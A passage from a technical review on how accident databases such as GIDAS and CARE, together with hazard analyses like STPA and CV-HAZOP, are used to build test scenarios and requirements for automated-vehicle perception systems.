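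Severity thresholds exclude many of the events that a perception developer would most like to see. CARE excludes accidents that caused only property damage, GIDAS requires an injury, and CISS requires a towed vehicle. Wu and colleagues point out that the two in-depth sources, GIDAS and CISS, therefore omit low-severity crashes, and that the exact severity cutoff is hard to determine. Whether a car needs towing, for example, depends on how it was hit as well as how fast.

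Some accidents go unrecorded even when they meet the threshold. The European Commission considers death figures highly comparable between countries, but injury figures less so. Injury figures depend on whether people call the police, whether the police record minor injuries, and how each country judges severity. If a developer finds that two countries differ in slight injuries to pedestrians, the difference may come from how their police record accidents.

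CARE's injury threshold excludes some cases of both hazards that the SMIRK team identified. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then jumps out of the way, no one is injured and CARE has no record of it. The same is true of ghost braking if a car brakes for a shadow and the vehicle behind stops just in time. Even a light bump from behind would fall below the threshold. CARE probably covers ghost braking less well than missed pedestrians, since many of the consequences of ghost braking are minor.

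Aviation shows that better coverage is possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the US reporting system. Most reports came through one channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff submitted 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. Bird strikes are relatively easy to report, however, because the crew will often notice them and can say what happened, whereas a driver whose car brakes for no visible reason may not know what the software detected.

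SHRP2 does not depend on anyone filing a report, because its cameras ran throughout ordinary trips, but it captured few crashes. Wu and colleagues used 116 rear-end events recorded by the striking car, compared with 861 reconstructed cases from GIDAS. They combined the sources and weighted them to represent the full range of severity. Weighting can correct the balance between mild and severe cases, but it cannot add a type of event that none of the sources contains.

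### Missing sensor data

An official records light conditions on a police form by choosing from a short list, so two accidents filed under the same kind of darkness could look very different to a camera. A street lamp might stand directly over the pedestrian in one, while in the other the nearest lamp might be behind her, so that she appears only as an outline. The Common Accident Data Set has no field for what a sensor detected.

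Event data recorders help show how the car moved. Wu and colleagues had 748 rear-end crash records from CISS and pre-crash recorder data from 408 striking cars, which they used to get each car's speed five seconds before impact. The recorders sampled one to ten times a second, so the slowest gave only a handful of readings for the whole approach. The study's CISS data did not include the distance to the car in front.

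Video from SHRP2 comes closer to what a developer needs, but researchers still have to extract measurements from it. Wu and colleagues had estimates of the distance to the car in front for 37 of the 116 events, which other researchers had made by processing the images. The cameras also differ from those a new car would carry. A team could use the footage to find out which situations occur, but before relying on it to test a detector, the team would have to show that results from one camera hold for another.

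Developers can therefore take the type of situation from an accident record, but they usually have to get the images elsewhere, by recording real driving, staging the scene or simulating it. They cannot use the record to check that these images match what happened. If a simulated pedestrian is easier to see than the real one was, the detector may pass the test even though it would have missed the real pedestrian.

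### No count of exposure

To turn a count of accidents into a rate, a developer also needs the exposure, which accident records do not contain.

Suppose that 30% of a city's pedestrian accidents happen in rain. If it rains during 10% of driving time, an hour of driving in rain produces almost four times as many of these accidents as a dry hour, but if it rains during 30% of driving time, the two rates are equal. The accident records are the same in both cases, so comparing the rates also requires data on driving time. The same problem applies to every condition in an ODD, from darkness to snow.

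The European Commission reports numbers of accidents and victims, and deaths per million inhabitants. Population is a poor substitute for exposure because it does not show how far people drove or how often a car met a pedestrian at night. The most useful unit of exposure for a detector would be the encounter, because a requirement such as "no more than N misses per thousand encounters" needs a count of encounters in the same conditions.

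Accident records usually leave out how many people use a road, as the Tempe investigation shows. In the ten years before the crash, the records listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch of road. This might have meant that the road was safe to cross, or that hardly anyone crossed it. At the NTSB's request, the city counted people there for 24 hours in June 2018 and found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists. The investigators suspected that a musical event nearby had raised the count above that of a normal day. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side. A developer who planned tests from the accident record alone would have had no reason to include a pedestrian at that spot.

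### Causes coded for human drivers

Accident forms record why a person crashed. The Common Accident Data Set, for example, has fields for alcohol, drugs, distraction by a device and physical or mental impairment. These fields are reasonable, since the NTSB told the US Senate that most of the 36,560 US road deaths in 2018 could be directly linked to human error, such as driving while impaired, distracted or tired.

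A car that never drinks or gets tired would not necessarily avoid most of those deaths. The figure counts the times drivers failed. It leaves out the far more numerous times they coped with something odd and drove on, because those leave no accident to record. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that the driver of a conventional car is responsible for handling unforeseen situations, while a highly automated car has to handle them itself.

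Accident records give little reason to treat a life-size picture of a person on a billboard as a hazard, because it does not fool human drivers, but it could make SMIRK brake. The Tempe crash is a similar case with other sensors. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact, but the software did not classify her consistently.

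The opposite happens near the end of a long drive on a clear, empty motorway. A tired driver may drift out of the lane, and accident files contain many crashes attributed to fatigue. A camera that follows well-marked lanes works as well in the fifth hour as in the first. If a developer ranked conditions by the number of human accidents, the motorway would come near the top and the hoarding might not appear at all.

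Some conditions are hazardous for both human drivers and learned perception systems. A van parked beside a crossing hides a child from the driver and from the camera, and a wet road is slippery whether a person or a machine is driving. Accident records are a better guide to these conditions than to others, because the cause doesn't depend on who or what is observing the scene.

Zimmermann and colleagues deal with the mismatch by ignoring the original cause. For each replayed crash that automatic braking failed to prevent, they work out why. The other vehicle may have been hidden until too late, or the road may have been more slippery than the software assumed. In some cases the software may have waited because the driver could still have steered clear. They state that these causes do not explain the original crash. A developer can turn them into requirements more directly than an entry for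 alcohol or distraction, although in this study they depend on the assumption that a sensor detects everything in its field of view.

### What human crashes still show

A pedestrian struck at 60 km/h suffers the same injuries whether a person or a computer failed to brake, so records of crashes by human drivers remain good evidence of which situations are severe. They show how injuries vary with age and impact speed, and which kinds of collision tend to be fatal. They also contain combinations of road layout, obstruction and movement that have occurred on real roads, which may not be true of scenarios a team invents.

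This is a strong argument for using them to estimate the consequences of a crash, but not its likelihood. Severity also has to be tied to impact speed, because the average outcome of a type of human accident reflects how much the drivers braked, and an automated car may brake much earlier or hardly at all. In Tempe the car had slowed only from about 45 to 39 mph, and part of that was for a planned right turn.

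A learned system can also create situations that human drivers rarely do, such as ghost braking on an open road. Developers can use records of rear-end collisions to estimate how badly ghost braking might hurt the people in the car behind, but not how often the detector will cause it or which harmless objects might trigger it.

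## How are accident records turned into operating conditions and test scenarios?

A search of an accident database returns thousands of crashes, which a developer must reduce to a short list of conditions and situations for the specification. The developer first chooses an operating domain, discards the crashes outside it, and records which factors were present in each of the rest. The developer then groups similar crashes into scenarios, weights them to match a wider population, and sets a range for each quantity that can vary, such as speed.

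*Leveraging the GIDAS Database for the Criticality Analysis of Automated Driving Systems* (Babisch, Neurohr and colleagues, 2023) applies most of these steps to automated cars in German cities. The aim was to find out which circumstances make city driving dangerous, and how dangerous, before a particular car is designed. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the main figures and explains how the study fits into VVM, a German research project led by Bosch and BMW.

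### Choosing the domain and filtering the crashes

The choice of domain depends on what the car is supposed to do. In *Preliminary Estimates of Target Crash Populations for Concept Automated Vehicle Functions*, Yanagisawa, Najm and Rau describe planned functions using the same categories as crash databases: location, movements just before the crash, driving conditions, speed and the state of the driver. They then query two US national databases to count the crashes each function could address. For example, a traffic-jam assistant that works on highways at up to 60 km/h corresponds to low-speed highway crashes.

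Many earlier presentations cited a US study that attributed 93% of crashes to human error, and treated that figure as the share that automation might prevent, whatever the function. Yanagisawa and colleagues match crashes to individual functions, which is more informative, but they assume that each function will work across its whole intended range. Their count identifies the crashes a car would face without testing whether its sensors could handle them.

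Babisch and colleagues kept only urban accidents that involved a passenger car, which left 15,417 of the 38,571 reconstructed accidents in GIDAS. Other teams filter more narrowly. Zimmermann and colleagues selected front-to-side crashes, which represented about 45,000 injury crashes, and then filtered them further.

PROSPECT, an EU project on cars that brake or steer by themselves to avoid cyclists and pedestrians, started with 4,406 car-cyclist and 1,768 car-pedestrian crashes from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS). It kept only crashes between one car and one cyclist or pedestrian, which left 4,231 with cyclists and 1,574 with pedestrians (Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues, 2019, *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*).

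Two-party crashes are easier to simulate, but keeping only those crashes removed 4% of the cyclist crashes and 11% of the pedestrian crashes. This filter would remove a crash in which a car hit two children crossing together, for example. It has the same effect as an excluded use but is easier to overlook because it is in a database query. If the specification does not also state the filter, readers may assume that the tests covered every kind of pedestrian crash in the database.

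### Translating experts' factors into database queries

Babisch and colleagues began with a list of 166 factors that experts thought might make a traffic situation more dangerous. The list included an obstructed view, dark clothing, reduced grip on the road, and another road user ignoring the right of way.

Before anyone can search a database for an "obstructed view", someone must decide which fields and values count as one. The team wrote a query for each factor in SQL, a standard database language, to return every accident in which the factor was present. They went straight from the everyday description to the query, although they acknowledged that a formal definition should normally come in between. Without one, two analysts can search for the same phrase and get different accidents. Neurohr and colleagues illustrate such a definition with a rule that counts rain as heavy when its intensity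 exceeds 50, a threshold that anyone who disagrees can see and change.

The team could identify 116 of the 166 factors in GIDAS. Every later step omits the other 50 (30%), so their absence from the results does not show that they are harmless. For instance, if investigators never recorded whether a pedestrian hesitated at the kerb, no query can find the accidents in which hesitation mattered.

The accident records become a large table with one row per accident and one column per factor, containing a 1 where the factor was present and a 0 where it was not. Accidents had about six factors on average. *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database*, by Schoenawa and Neurohr, gives the example of a fatal accident with 16, including darkness, rain, a junction with tram rails, worn lane markings, dark clothing, a pedestrian crossing the road and somebody running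 a red light. A workshop might well list all of these separately without thinking to combine them in one test.

Fewer than 1% of accidents had none of the factors. Neurohr and colleagues treat the GIDAS results as evidence, but not proof, that the number of important factors is manageable and that these factors leave traces in the data, both of which their method assumes. The evidence is weak because some factors are very broad. An accident at a junction counts as having a known factor even if nobody had listed its real cause.

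A more serious limitation for perception is that the 166 factors exclude those that matter only because a car relies on sensors. The project grouped those separately from factors that matter to traffic in general. Some of the 166, such as dark clothing, clearly affect cameras too, but Neurohr and colleagues point out that errors such as misclassification or overexposure from sun glare can only be characterised for a specific implementation. The accidents involving dark clothing that a GIDAS query finds cannot show how often a particular detector would miss the person wearing it.

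### From a count to a risk

GIDAS over-represents serious accidents, so each case carries a weight. In the extract that Neurohr and colleagues print, an accident with slight injuries represents 9 to 13 accidents in the national statistics, and one with serious injuries represents 4 to 6. Without these weights, factors common in serious accidents would have looked too frequent.

The weighting probably also explains a discrepancy in the published figures. Neurohr and colleagues give 15,417 accidents in the domain, but their percentages fit a total of 12,997, the number of cases that Schoenawa and Neurohr report. The national estimates are consistent with 12,997 being the weighted total.

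The team defined the risk associated with a factor as a product of three probabilities, all within the chosen domain:

risk = P(factor) × P(accident | factor) × P(severity | accident, factor)

The vertical bar means "given". The terms correspond to how often drivers meet the factor, how often an accident follows, and how often that accident is severe. Nobody had measured how often drivers in German cities meet an obstructed view, so the team could not calculate the first two terms separately. But their product is the rate at which the factor and an accident occur together, and Bayes' rule allows the team to write it another way:

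risk = P(factor | accident) × P(accident) × P(severity | accident, factor)

Accident records give the share of accidents that involved the factor and the share of those that were severe. The only other figure needed is the overall accident rate per kilometre.

The published results imply about 826 injury accidents involving a passenger car per billion kilometres driven in German cities. An obstructed view was present in 22.9% of them, which gives 189 per billion kilometres. At least one person was seriously injured or killed in 17.2% of these obstructed-view accidents, which gives about 33 per billion kilometres.

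| Factor | Injury accidents per billion km |
|---|---|
| Strong braking by a road user | 476 |
| Junction | 457 |
| Crossing paths | 455 |
| Reduced grip on the road | 203 |
| Obstructed view | 189 |
| Another road user ignoring the right of way | 168 |
| Dark clothing of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 126 |
| Passing a parked vehicle | 113 |
| Pedestrian on the road | 96 |

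These are nine of the 20 highest-ranked factors. Their risks cannot be added together because most accidents involve several of them. The top three alone add up to 1,388, well above the total of 826.

The ranking also does not identify causes. Strong braking ranks first, but drivers often brake hard because they are already in danger. A developer who based a requirement directly on the ranking might try to prevent hard braking and make the car less safe. Neurohr and colleagues sensibly use the ranking to decide which factors to examine first in a separate causal analysis.

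The order also depends on the severity chosen. An obstructed view is associated with slightly more accidents causing serious or fatal injury than ignoring the right of way (32.6 against 30.2 per billion kilometres), but with fewer than half as many fatal accidents (0.4 against 0.9). The fatal rates are based on little data, equivalent after weighting to about six accidents with an obstructed view and 14 in which somebody ignored the right of way.

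### Why the share of crashes is not enough

The GIDAS method does not need exposure data for each factor, but without them it cannot distinguish a dangerous factor from a merely common one. For example, a city might have 1,000 crashes in 100 million kilometres of driving, with 30% of the crashes but only 10% of the driving in the dark (the same invented proportions as for rain).

| | Crashes | Distance driven | Crashes per million km in that condition |
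|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 300 | 10 million km | 30 |
| Daylight | 700 | 90 million km | 7.8 |

A crash is about 3.9 times as likely per kilometre driven in the dark as per kilometre driven in daylight. The GIDAS formula would rank daylight as riskier, at 7 crashes per million kilometres compared with 3 for darkness, because it divides both crash counts by the total distance driven in the city.

Both calculations are correct, and a developer needs both. The formula shows where most of the harm occurs, which helps the developer decide what to work on first. The rate in each condition shows how much harder the car's task may be in the dark, and therefore how including darkness in the ODD may affect the crash rate. Excluding darkness in this city would remove 30% of the crashes but lower the crash rate by only 22%, from 10 to 7.8 per million kilometres.

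The ratio is very sensitive to the exposure figure. It would be 8.1 if 5% of the driving happened in the dark, and 1.7 if 20% did. A team that guesses the amount of night driving could therefore badly misjudge how dangerous night driving is, even with perfect accident records. The ratio also describes human drivers, who are more likely to be drunk or tired at night, so it is not safe to assume that a detector's miss rate rises by the same factor.

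### Grouping crashes into scenarios

A test needs to specify who moves where, as well as conditions such as a wet road. Petzold, Unger and Liers, of the traffic accident research institute at Dresden University of Technology, therefore group urban car accidents from GIDAS by manoeuvre. They use these groups to build a catalogue of scenarios with adjustable parameters, mostly for simulation, with a selection for physical test tracks.

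The GIDAS factors can help with grouping because the table shows which of them occur together. About 80% of accidents with an obstructed view also involved crossing paths. Babisch and colleagues used the phi coefficient to measure the link between every pair of factors. It is 0 when two yes-or-no factors are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. The coefficient was 0.35 for crossing paths and ignoring the right of way, and 0.27 for crossing paths and an obstructed view.

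Accidents can be more severe when several factors occur together. Of all accidents with crossing paths, 15% caused serious or fatal injury. When the view was also obstructed and somebody ignored the right of way, 21% did. This would justify a scenario in which a cyclist rides out of a side street from behind a parked van without giving way, which a test plan that varied one factor at a time would not include.

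Grouping crashes into scenarios always leaves some out. PROSPECT's scenarios, called use cases, covered 77% of the car-cyclist crashes but only 44% of the car-pedestrian crashes. A system could avoid every collision in the pedestrian scenarios without being tested on the kinds of crash that make up the other 56%. Test results should therefore be reported with the percentage of crashes that the scenarios cover.

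### Weighting German crashes to represent Europe

PROSPECT wanted to estimate how many lives its systems would save across the EU, but its detailed crash data came from two German regions. Kovaceva and colleagues describe a method for bridging the gap. Analysts use a decision tree to sort the detailed crashes into groups with similar characteristics, and then sort the official European crash data by the same rules. For each group and level of injury, they divide the European count by the count in the detailed data. If a group had 50 seriously injured cyclists in GIDAS and 5,000 in Europe, each of the 50 would count 100 times. (These numbers are invented.)

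The rules can use only details that both databases record. Suppose obstructed views are more common in German cities than elsewhere in Europe, and the European data do not record whether the view was obstructed. The weighting would then apply the German proportion to the whole continent. Weighting corrects known differences between two sets of crashes, and the result can look more precise than it is.

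Because a simulated system can differ from the real one, the project also tested a prototype on a track after replaying each crash with a model of the new system. Kovaceva and colleagues combine the results using Bayesian statistics. They first estimate the chance that the system avoids a crash from the simulations, then adjust that estimate using the track tests. For example, if the system avoided 80 of 100 simulated crashes and all 10 crashes staged on the track, the estimate would be 82% with track tests and simulations weighted equally, and 87% with each track test given five times the weight of a simulation.

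The method requires analysts to state this weight openly, which is an advantage over blending the results by intuition. But it cannot make up for what the track tests leave out. Kovaceva and colleagues note that these tests are limited in number and use dummies. The method also assumes that the prototype avoids every collision on the track, so its estimates of impact speed in the crashes the car fails to avoid come from simulation alone.

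### Setting parameter ranges

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) calls a scenario functional when it is only a description, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle". It becomes a logical scenario when the developer gives each quantity a range, such as a car speed of 20 to 60 km/h and a walking speed of 3 to 8 km/h. A simulator needs a concrete scenario, which has a single value for each quantity.

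Accident records can supply the ranges, but one pitfall of taking them directly from the data is that each added range excludes more crashes. If a team keeps the middle 90% of values for each of five unrelated quantities, only 59% of the crashes fall within all five ranges. The excluded crashes are the more extreme ones, such as a child running unusually fast towards an unusually fast car.

Accident records also contain only encounters that ended in a crash. A driver who approaches a crossing at 25 km/h usually manages to stop, so such approaches are rare in the records even if they are common on the road. Crash data would therefore overstate the speeds at which cars meet pedestrians. This is acceptable when choosing difficult tests, but a developer who used the same speed distribution to estimate how often the detector will fail in ordinary driving would get the wrong answer.

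Recordings of ordinary traffic can supply the distribution of scenario parameters. Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein (2024), in *scenario.center*, describe a database that automatically finds scenarios in such recordings and models how their parameters vary and depend on one another. A team that drew speed and distance independently could easily produce a combination no driver would choose, such as following a lorry at 100 km/h with a gap of 2 m.

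Schuldes and colleagues also describe a problem with replaying recorded events. If the simulated car brakes where the original did not, the car behind follows its recorded path and hits it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. They address this by letting a driver model take over the other vehicle when such a conflict arises. Replays of accident reconstructions can have the same problem. It matters particularly for ghost braking, where the danger depends almost entirely on how the driver behind reacts.

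### How Waymo selects scenarios

Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco and Phoenix in 2022. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company drew its test scenarios from human drivers' crashes and near crashes, its own testing, and experts' knowledge of the car's design and operational design domain (ODD).

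This combination fills some of the gaps in accident data. An engineer who knows where the sensors are can suggest a test in which a low object passes through a spot they cover poorly, even if human drivers have never had trouble there. Each new ODD also brings different situations. Waymo was preparing the same driving system for taxis in dense cities and for lorries on highways between Houston and Dallas, and scenarios full of pedestrians at junctions would be a poor test of a lorry at highway speed. The company therefore keeps adding scenarios as it tests and as it expands the ODD.

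The tests cover situations where somebody else does something surprising and the Waymo car has to respond urgently, for example when another driver runs a red light at high speed. They do not cover sensor failures, which Waymo examines by other methods. They also would not show how often the car brakes for no reason, because then the Waymo car itself creates the danger.

Waymo runs most of the tests in simulation, using sensor data that it recorded on a test track or generated from a model of the sensors, so the perception system has to find the other road user in noisy data. This is considerably better than replaying an accident file with an idealised camera, provided that the staged or simulated scene is as hard to perceive as a real one.

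To pass, the car has to do at least about as well as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. Waymo groups scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, and makes the comparison separately for each group so that good results with cars cannot hide poor results with cyclists. The model is a demanding benchmark, since in reconstructions of fatal crashes it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it took the role of the driver who had to respond.

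Unlike Babisch and colleagues, Waymo does not weight its scenarios by how often they occur. Kusano and colleagues say that the tests are not meant to estimate an overall crash rate, but also that the collection converges on a representative set for a given ODD. Without weights, "representative" can only mean that the set includes the relevant kinds of situation. Kusano and colleagues all worked for Waymo, so the paper is the company's own account of how well the set does this.

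### Adding perception errors to real crash scenarios

Zhang and colleagues point out that a triggering condition, such as glare that hides the vehicle ahead, leads to harm only in a traffic situation where the failure matters, such as driving close behind that vehicle on a highway. Accident records contain many dangerous traffic situations but much less information about the conditions that would make a particular detector fail.

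Some teams use judgement to add conditions that are likely to trigger perception errors. The EU project SAFE-UP searched the European accident database CARE for the most frequent types of crash. SAFE-UP's *Use case definitions and initial safety-critical scenarios* also considers rain, snow and fog because they can impair sensors. This identifies conditions worth testing, but teams still have to measure how those conditions affect the detector.

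Galloway (2023) took such measurements for his Virginia Tech master's thesis, *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes*, though under test-track conditions and not in bad weather. He started with a US database of police-reported crashes and selected the junction crashes that an automated urban taxi might encounter. He used these to build scenarios that represent a high percentage of them. The scenarios include a car running into the one ahead, a car turning left across another's path, and two cars crossing at right angles.

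Galloway then staged the scenarios on a closed road with a converted Lincoln saloon carrying cameras and lidar. He used precise satellite positioning to track the other vehicle's actual movement and compared this with the position, direction and speed reported by the perception system. The comparison gave the size of the perception error in the kind of situation that leads to crashes, information that accident databases do not contain.

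In the last step, he simulated collisions in which the car braked, or braked while steering left or right. He ran each simulation twice, once with the other vehicle where a perfect perception system would place it and once where the real system had placed it, and estimated the injuries to the people in both vehicles. The perception errors changed the estimated risk of injury, mainly by changing the direction of the force in the collision. The size of the change depended on the type of crash and the evasive manoeuvre. For example, if the perception system places a turning car slightly too far forward, the software may predict an impact on the rear wing when the impact will actually be on the driver's door.

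A developer could use this result to set different accuracy requirements for different situations. A limit such as SMIRK's 50 cm on position error is the same in every situation, but the same error may hardly matter behind a stationary car and matter a great deal when another car is turning across the road. Galloway's measurements come from one test vehicle, and the collisions were all between vehicles. He studied errors in locating a vehicle that the system had detected, so his results do not show what happens when it misses a pedestrian.

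## How does hazard analysis find perception failures that no record contains?

A team can start a hazard analysis with the whole car, list the dangerous things it might do, and trace each one back to an error in perception. It can also start with the camera and ask what could go wrong at each step between the scene and the detector's output.

### Rating a failure to brake

Suppose that a pedestrian walks into the path of a driverless car in a town and the car does not brake to a stop. ISO 26262 calls for a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which the team gives this event three ratings. Abbaspour and colleagues set out the scales:

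| Rating | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: how badly the event could injure someone | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain |
| Exposure: how likely the car is to be in this situation | E1: very low probability | E4: high probability |
| Controllability: whether the people involved can avoid the harm | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

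The three classes determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard provides a lookup table, but when all three classes are 1 or above, adding their numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total is rated "quality management", with no ASIL.

A team might rate the failure to brake as S3 because the impact could kill, E4 because people often cross in front of cars in towns, and C3 because nobody in the car is driving. The total is 10, so the event is ASIL D. If the car had a driver who could normally step in, controllability would fall to C2 and the rating to ASIL C. The SMIRK team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because it relied on the driver in this way.

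A difference of one class changes the level by one, so two teams that differ by one class on both severity and controllability can end up two levels apart. The ratings determine how rigorously the team must guard against the event, but they don't depend on why the car failed to brake, so the team still has to find the causes.

### Choosing which events to rate

A HARA can only rate events that somebody has listed. Under ISO 26262, a team lists the possible malfunctions of each function and combines them with the situations in which the car operates. The list grows quickly, even for a fairly narrow task. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier project that analysed a driverless vehicle for protecting roadworks on the hard shoulder. The team identified 37 malfunctions and 108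 scenes, and from these generated more than 21,000 scenarios. Automatic filtering reduced them to 750, which experts had to assess by hand.

Many of the scenarios duplicated one another, because an inaccurate lane detector, a wrong position on the map and a faulty steering signal can all send a car into oncoming traffic. Graubohm and colleagues therefore list what the car might do wrong rather than which faults might cause it. The car can fail to accelerate, brake or turn when it should, or do any of these when it shouldn't. These six deviations cover all 37 malfunctions, and combining them with the 108 scenes would give 648 cases before filtering.

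The team tried this on a scenario in which a pedestrian appears from behind an obstruction, walks to the middle of the road and waits. The car should slow down, move away from her within its lane and pass. Experts found that the car could endanger her by not slowing down, accelerating or turning towards her. It could endanger its passengers by braking sharply or steering off the road. The team also listed failing to move over as a deviation, but the published results contain no hazard for it and no explanation. The experts may have judged it harmless at low speed, or they may have overlooked it.

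Starting from behaviour makes the list shorter but leaves out which component to fix. A team that begins with "the car does not brake" has to work back to the component afterwards, a step it would not need if it began with a faulty lane detector.

### STPA: from a missing brake command to a false picture

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for this kind of tracing. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that each controller contains a process model and a control algorithm. The process model represents whatever the controller controls, and the algorithm uses that model to choose a command. If the process model is wrong, a correct algorithm can still choose a dangerous command.

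Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied STPA to a driverless car that meets a pedestrian. They worked in five steps:

1. **Name the loss and the hazard.** The loss is death or injury, and the hazard is that the car comes closer to a pedestrian than an appropriate minimum distance. They identified two behaviours that could cause this: failing to brake to a standstill for someone in the lane, and leaving the lane towards someone nearby.
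2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows the sensors, controllers and actuators (the parts that steer and brake), and what passes between them.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early or late, or too long or short. The team found 14 unsafe actions among the planned path, the control commands and the steering by a remote human operator.
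4. **Write loss scenarios.** The analyst works back around the control loop to explain each unsafe action, for example by naming a sensor that supplied false data.
5. **Describe the triggering conditions.** The analyst asks what in the surroundings could set off each scenario, and which functional insufficiency would let it do so. The team added this step to the usual method.

In the braking example, the unsafe control action is that the path planner sends no command to stop. A planner that works as designed would have sent one if its process model had contained a pedestrian in the lane. The analyst then asks how the model could have no pedestrian there. The detector may have missed her because she was wearing dark clothing on an unlit street. It may have found her but placed her on the pavement, or its report may have arrived half a second late. These explanations lead to different requirements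 on missed detections, position error and delay.

Hazard analysis can also find failures like the one in Tempe, where the software had detected the woman but predicted the wrong path for her. An analyst who asked how a planner could fail to brake for a detected object might have thought of this failure before any crash, although that is much easier to say in hindsight.

Writing out the scenarios leads the analyst to weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet. The worked example in ISO 21448 skips this step and goes straight from unsafe actions to causal factors. Graubohm and colleagues think this could severely limit the triggering conditions a team finds, because the team then considers only insufficiencies it already knows about.

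A hazard analysis that only sets rules for control commands can miss perception failures. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) derives a rule that an emergency brake must act when an object is approaching and the system detects an imminent collision. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the brake can do nothing and still comply with this rule. The paper treats such rules as a guide to the lower-level requirements that a perception developer needs, including one for correct detection.

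STPA also depends heavily on its first step, in which the team lists dangerous behaviours. Graubohm and colleagues stress that STPA contributes little to finding hazards, although several publications present it as a way to do so. If the team leaves a dangerous behaviour off the list, it will not identify the commands that could cause that behaviour or why the system might issue them. A team that listed only "fails to brake" could complete every later step carefully and never consider ghost braking.

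### HAZOP: guide words applied to what the camera sees

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry, where engineers asked what would happen if each pipe in a plant carried more than intended, less than intended or nothing at all. Words such as "more", "less" and "none" are called guide words, and they are meant to make experts consider deviations they might otherwise miss.

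In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied the method to computer vision. They followed information instead of chemicals, from the light source through the air to the objects in the scene, then into the camera and through the software. They divided this route into seven parts and described each by parameters, such as a light's brightness or an object's texture. They paired 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. Several experts interpreted each combination separately and then compared their answers.

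Nine computer vision experts took a year over this work, according to a summary by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger in *ERCIM News*. The result was a public list of 947 entries, more than the number of combinations because some had several meanings. These four are typical:

| Parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Visual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a light source | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
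| Texture of an object | No | The surface is completely uniform | Software cannot match points between two images |
| Positions of several objects | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand at regular intervals | Software confuses one object with another |
| Reflectance of several objects | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | Software takes the mirrored scene for a real one |

Police would be unlikely to record any of these on an accident form. A row of identical railings does not confuse a human driver, but a pair of cameras that matches a post in one image to a different post in the other will misjudge how far away the railings are.

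A visual hazard is anything that makes an image harder to interpret, whether or not it endangers anyone, so "hazard" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the safety literature.

### Checking test images against the list

Researchers can use the list to find hazards that are missing from a set of test images. Zendel and colleagues did this for stereo vision, in which software compares the images from two cameras to calculate distances. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged 289 relevant and 552 not applicable. They could not assess the remaining 106 from the images alone. They then searched three widely used datasets for at least one example of each relevant hazard.

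| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006, indoor scenes | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014, indoor scenes | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI, road scenes | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even KITTI, the road dataset, contained only 26% of the hazards. Most of those found involved too much or too little light, surfaces with little texture, or objects hiding one another. All three datasets lacked many of the effects caused by multiple light sources, the air between camera and object, or the sensor itself. A good score on KITTI therefore does not show how a system copes with the missing effects. The 26% may slightly understate KITTI's coverage of road hazards, because the experts selected hazards for indoor rooms as well as roads.

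The researchers also tested whether the hazards affected performance. They outlined the affected areas in the images, ran six stereo algorithms, and counted the pixels where the result was wrong. For every algorithm on every dataset, the error rate was 5% to 123% higher inside the outlined areas than across the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas did not explain the difference.

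The KITTI results are the least reliable. To count errors, the researchers needed the true distances, which KITTI's makers had measured with a laser scanner. The scanner had trouble with many of the same things as the cameras, such as reflections and very dark materials. True distances were available for only 37% of the pixels in the outlined areas, compared with 46% overall.

This is good evidence that entries on the list correspond to real difficulties, but it doesn't show how many are missing. The six algorithms matched pixels using hand-written rules, so the experiment did not test how hazards affect a trained network.

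### The extension to lidar

Lidar also uses light, so it may fail in the same conditions as the camera. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) based a HAZOP of lidar on the stereo list. Five experts produced 136 entries, each linked to an existing camera entry. For example, a very dark object shows no texture or shading to the camera and returns no signal to the lidar. A highly transparent object is invisible to the camera, and the lidar measures the scenery behind it.

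They then looked for joint failures in A2D2, a dataset of driving scenes that Audi recorded with both sensors. Software flagged 3,455 of about 41,000 images for three camera hazards, and people checked the lidar data for each flagged image. The figures below exclude the software's false alarms.

| Camera hazard | Images | Lidar also degraded | Strongly degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,690 | 228 (8%) | 4 |
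| Particles, such as spray or fog | 623 | 426 (68%) | 181 |
| Underexposure | 94 | 52 (55%) | 14 |

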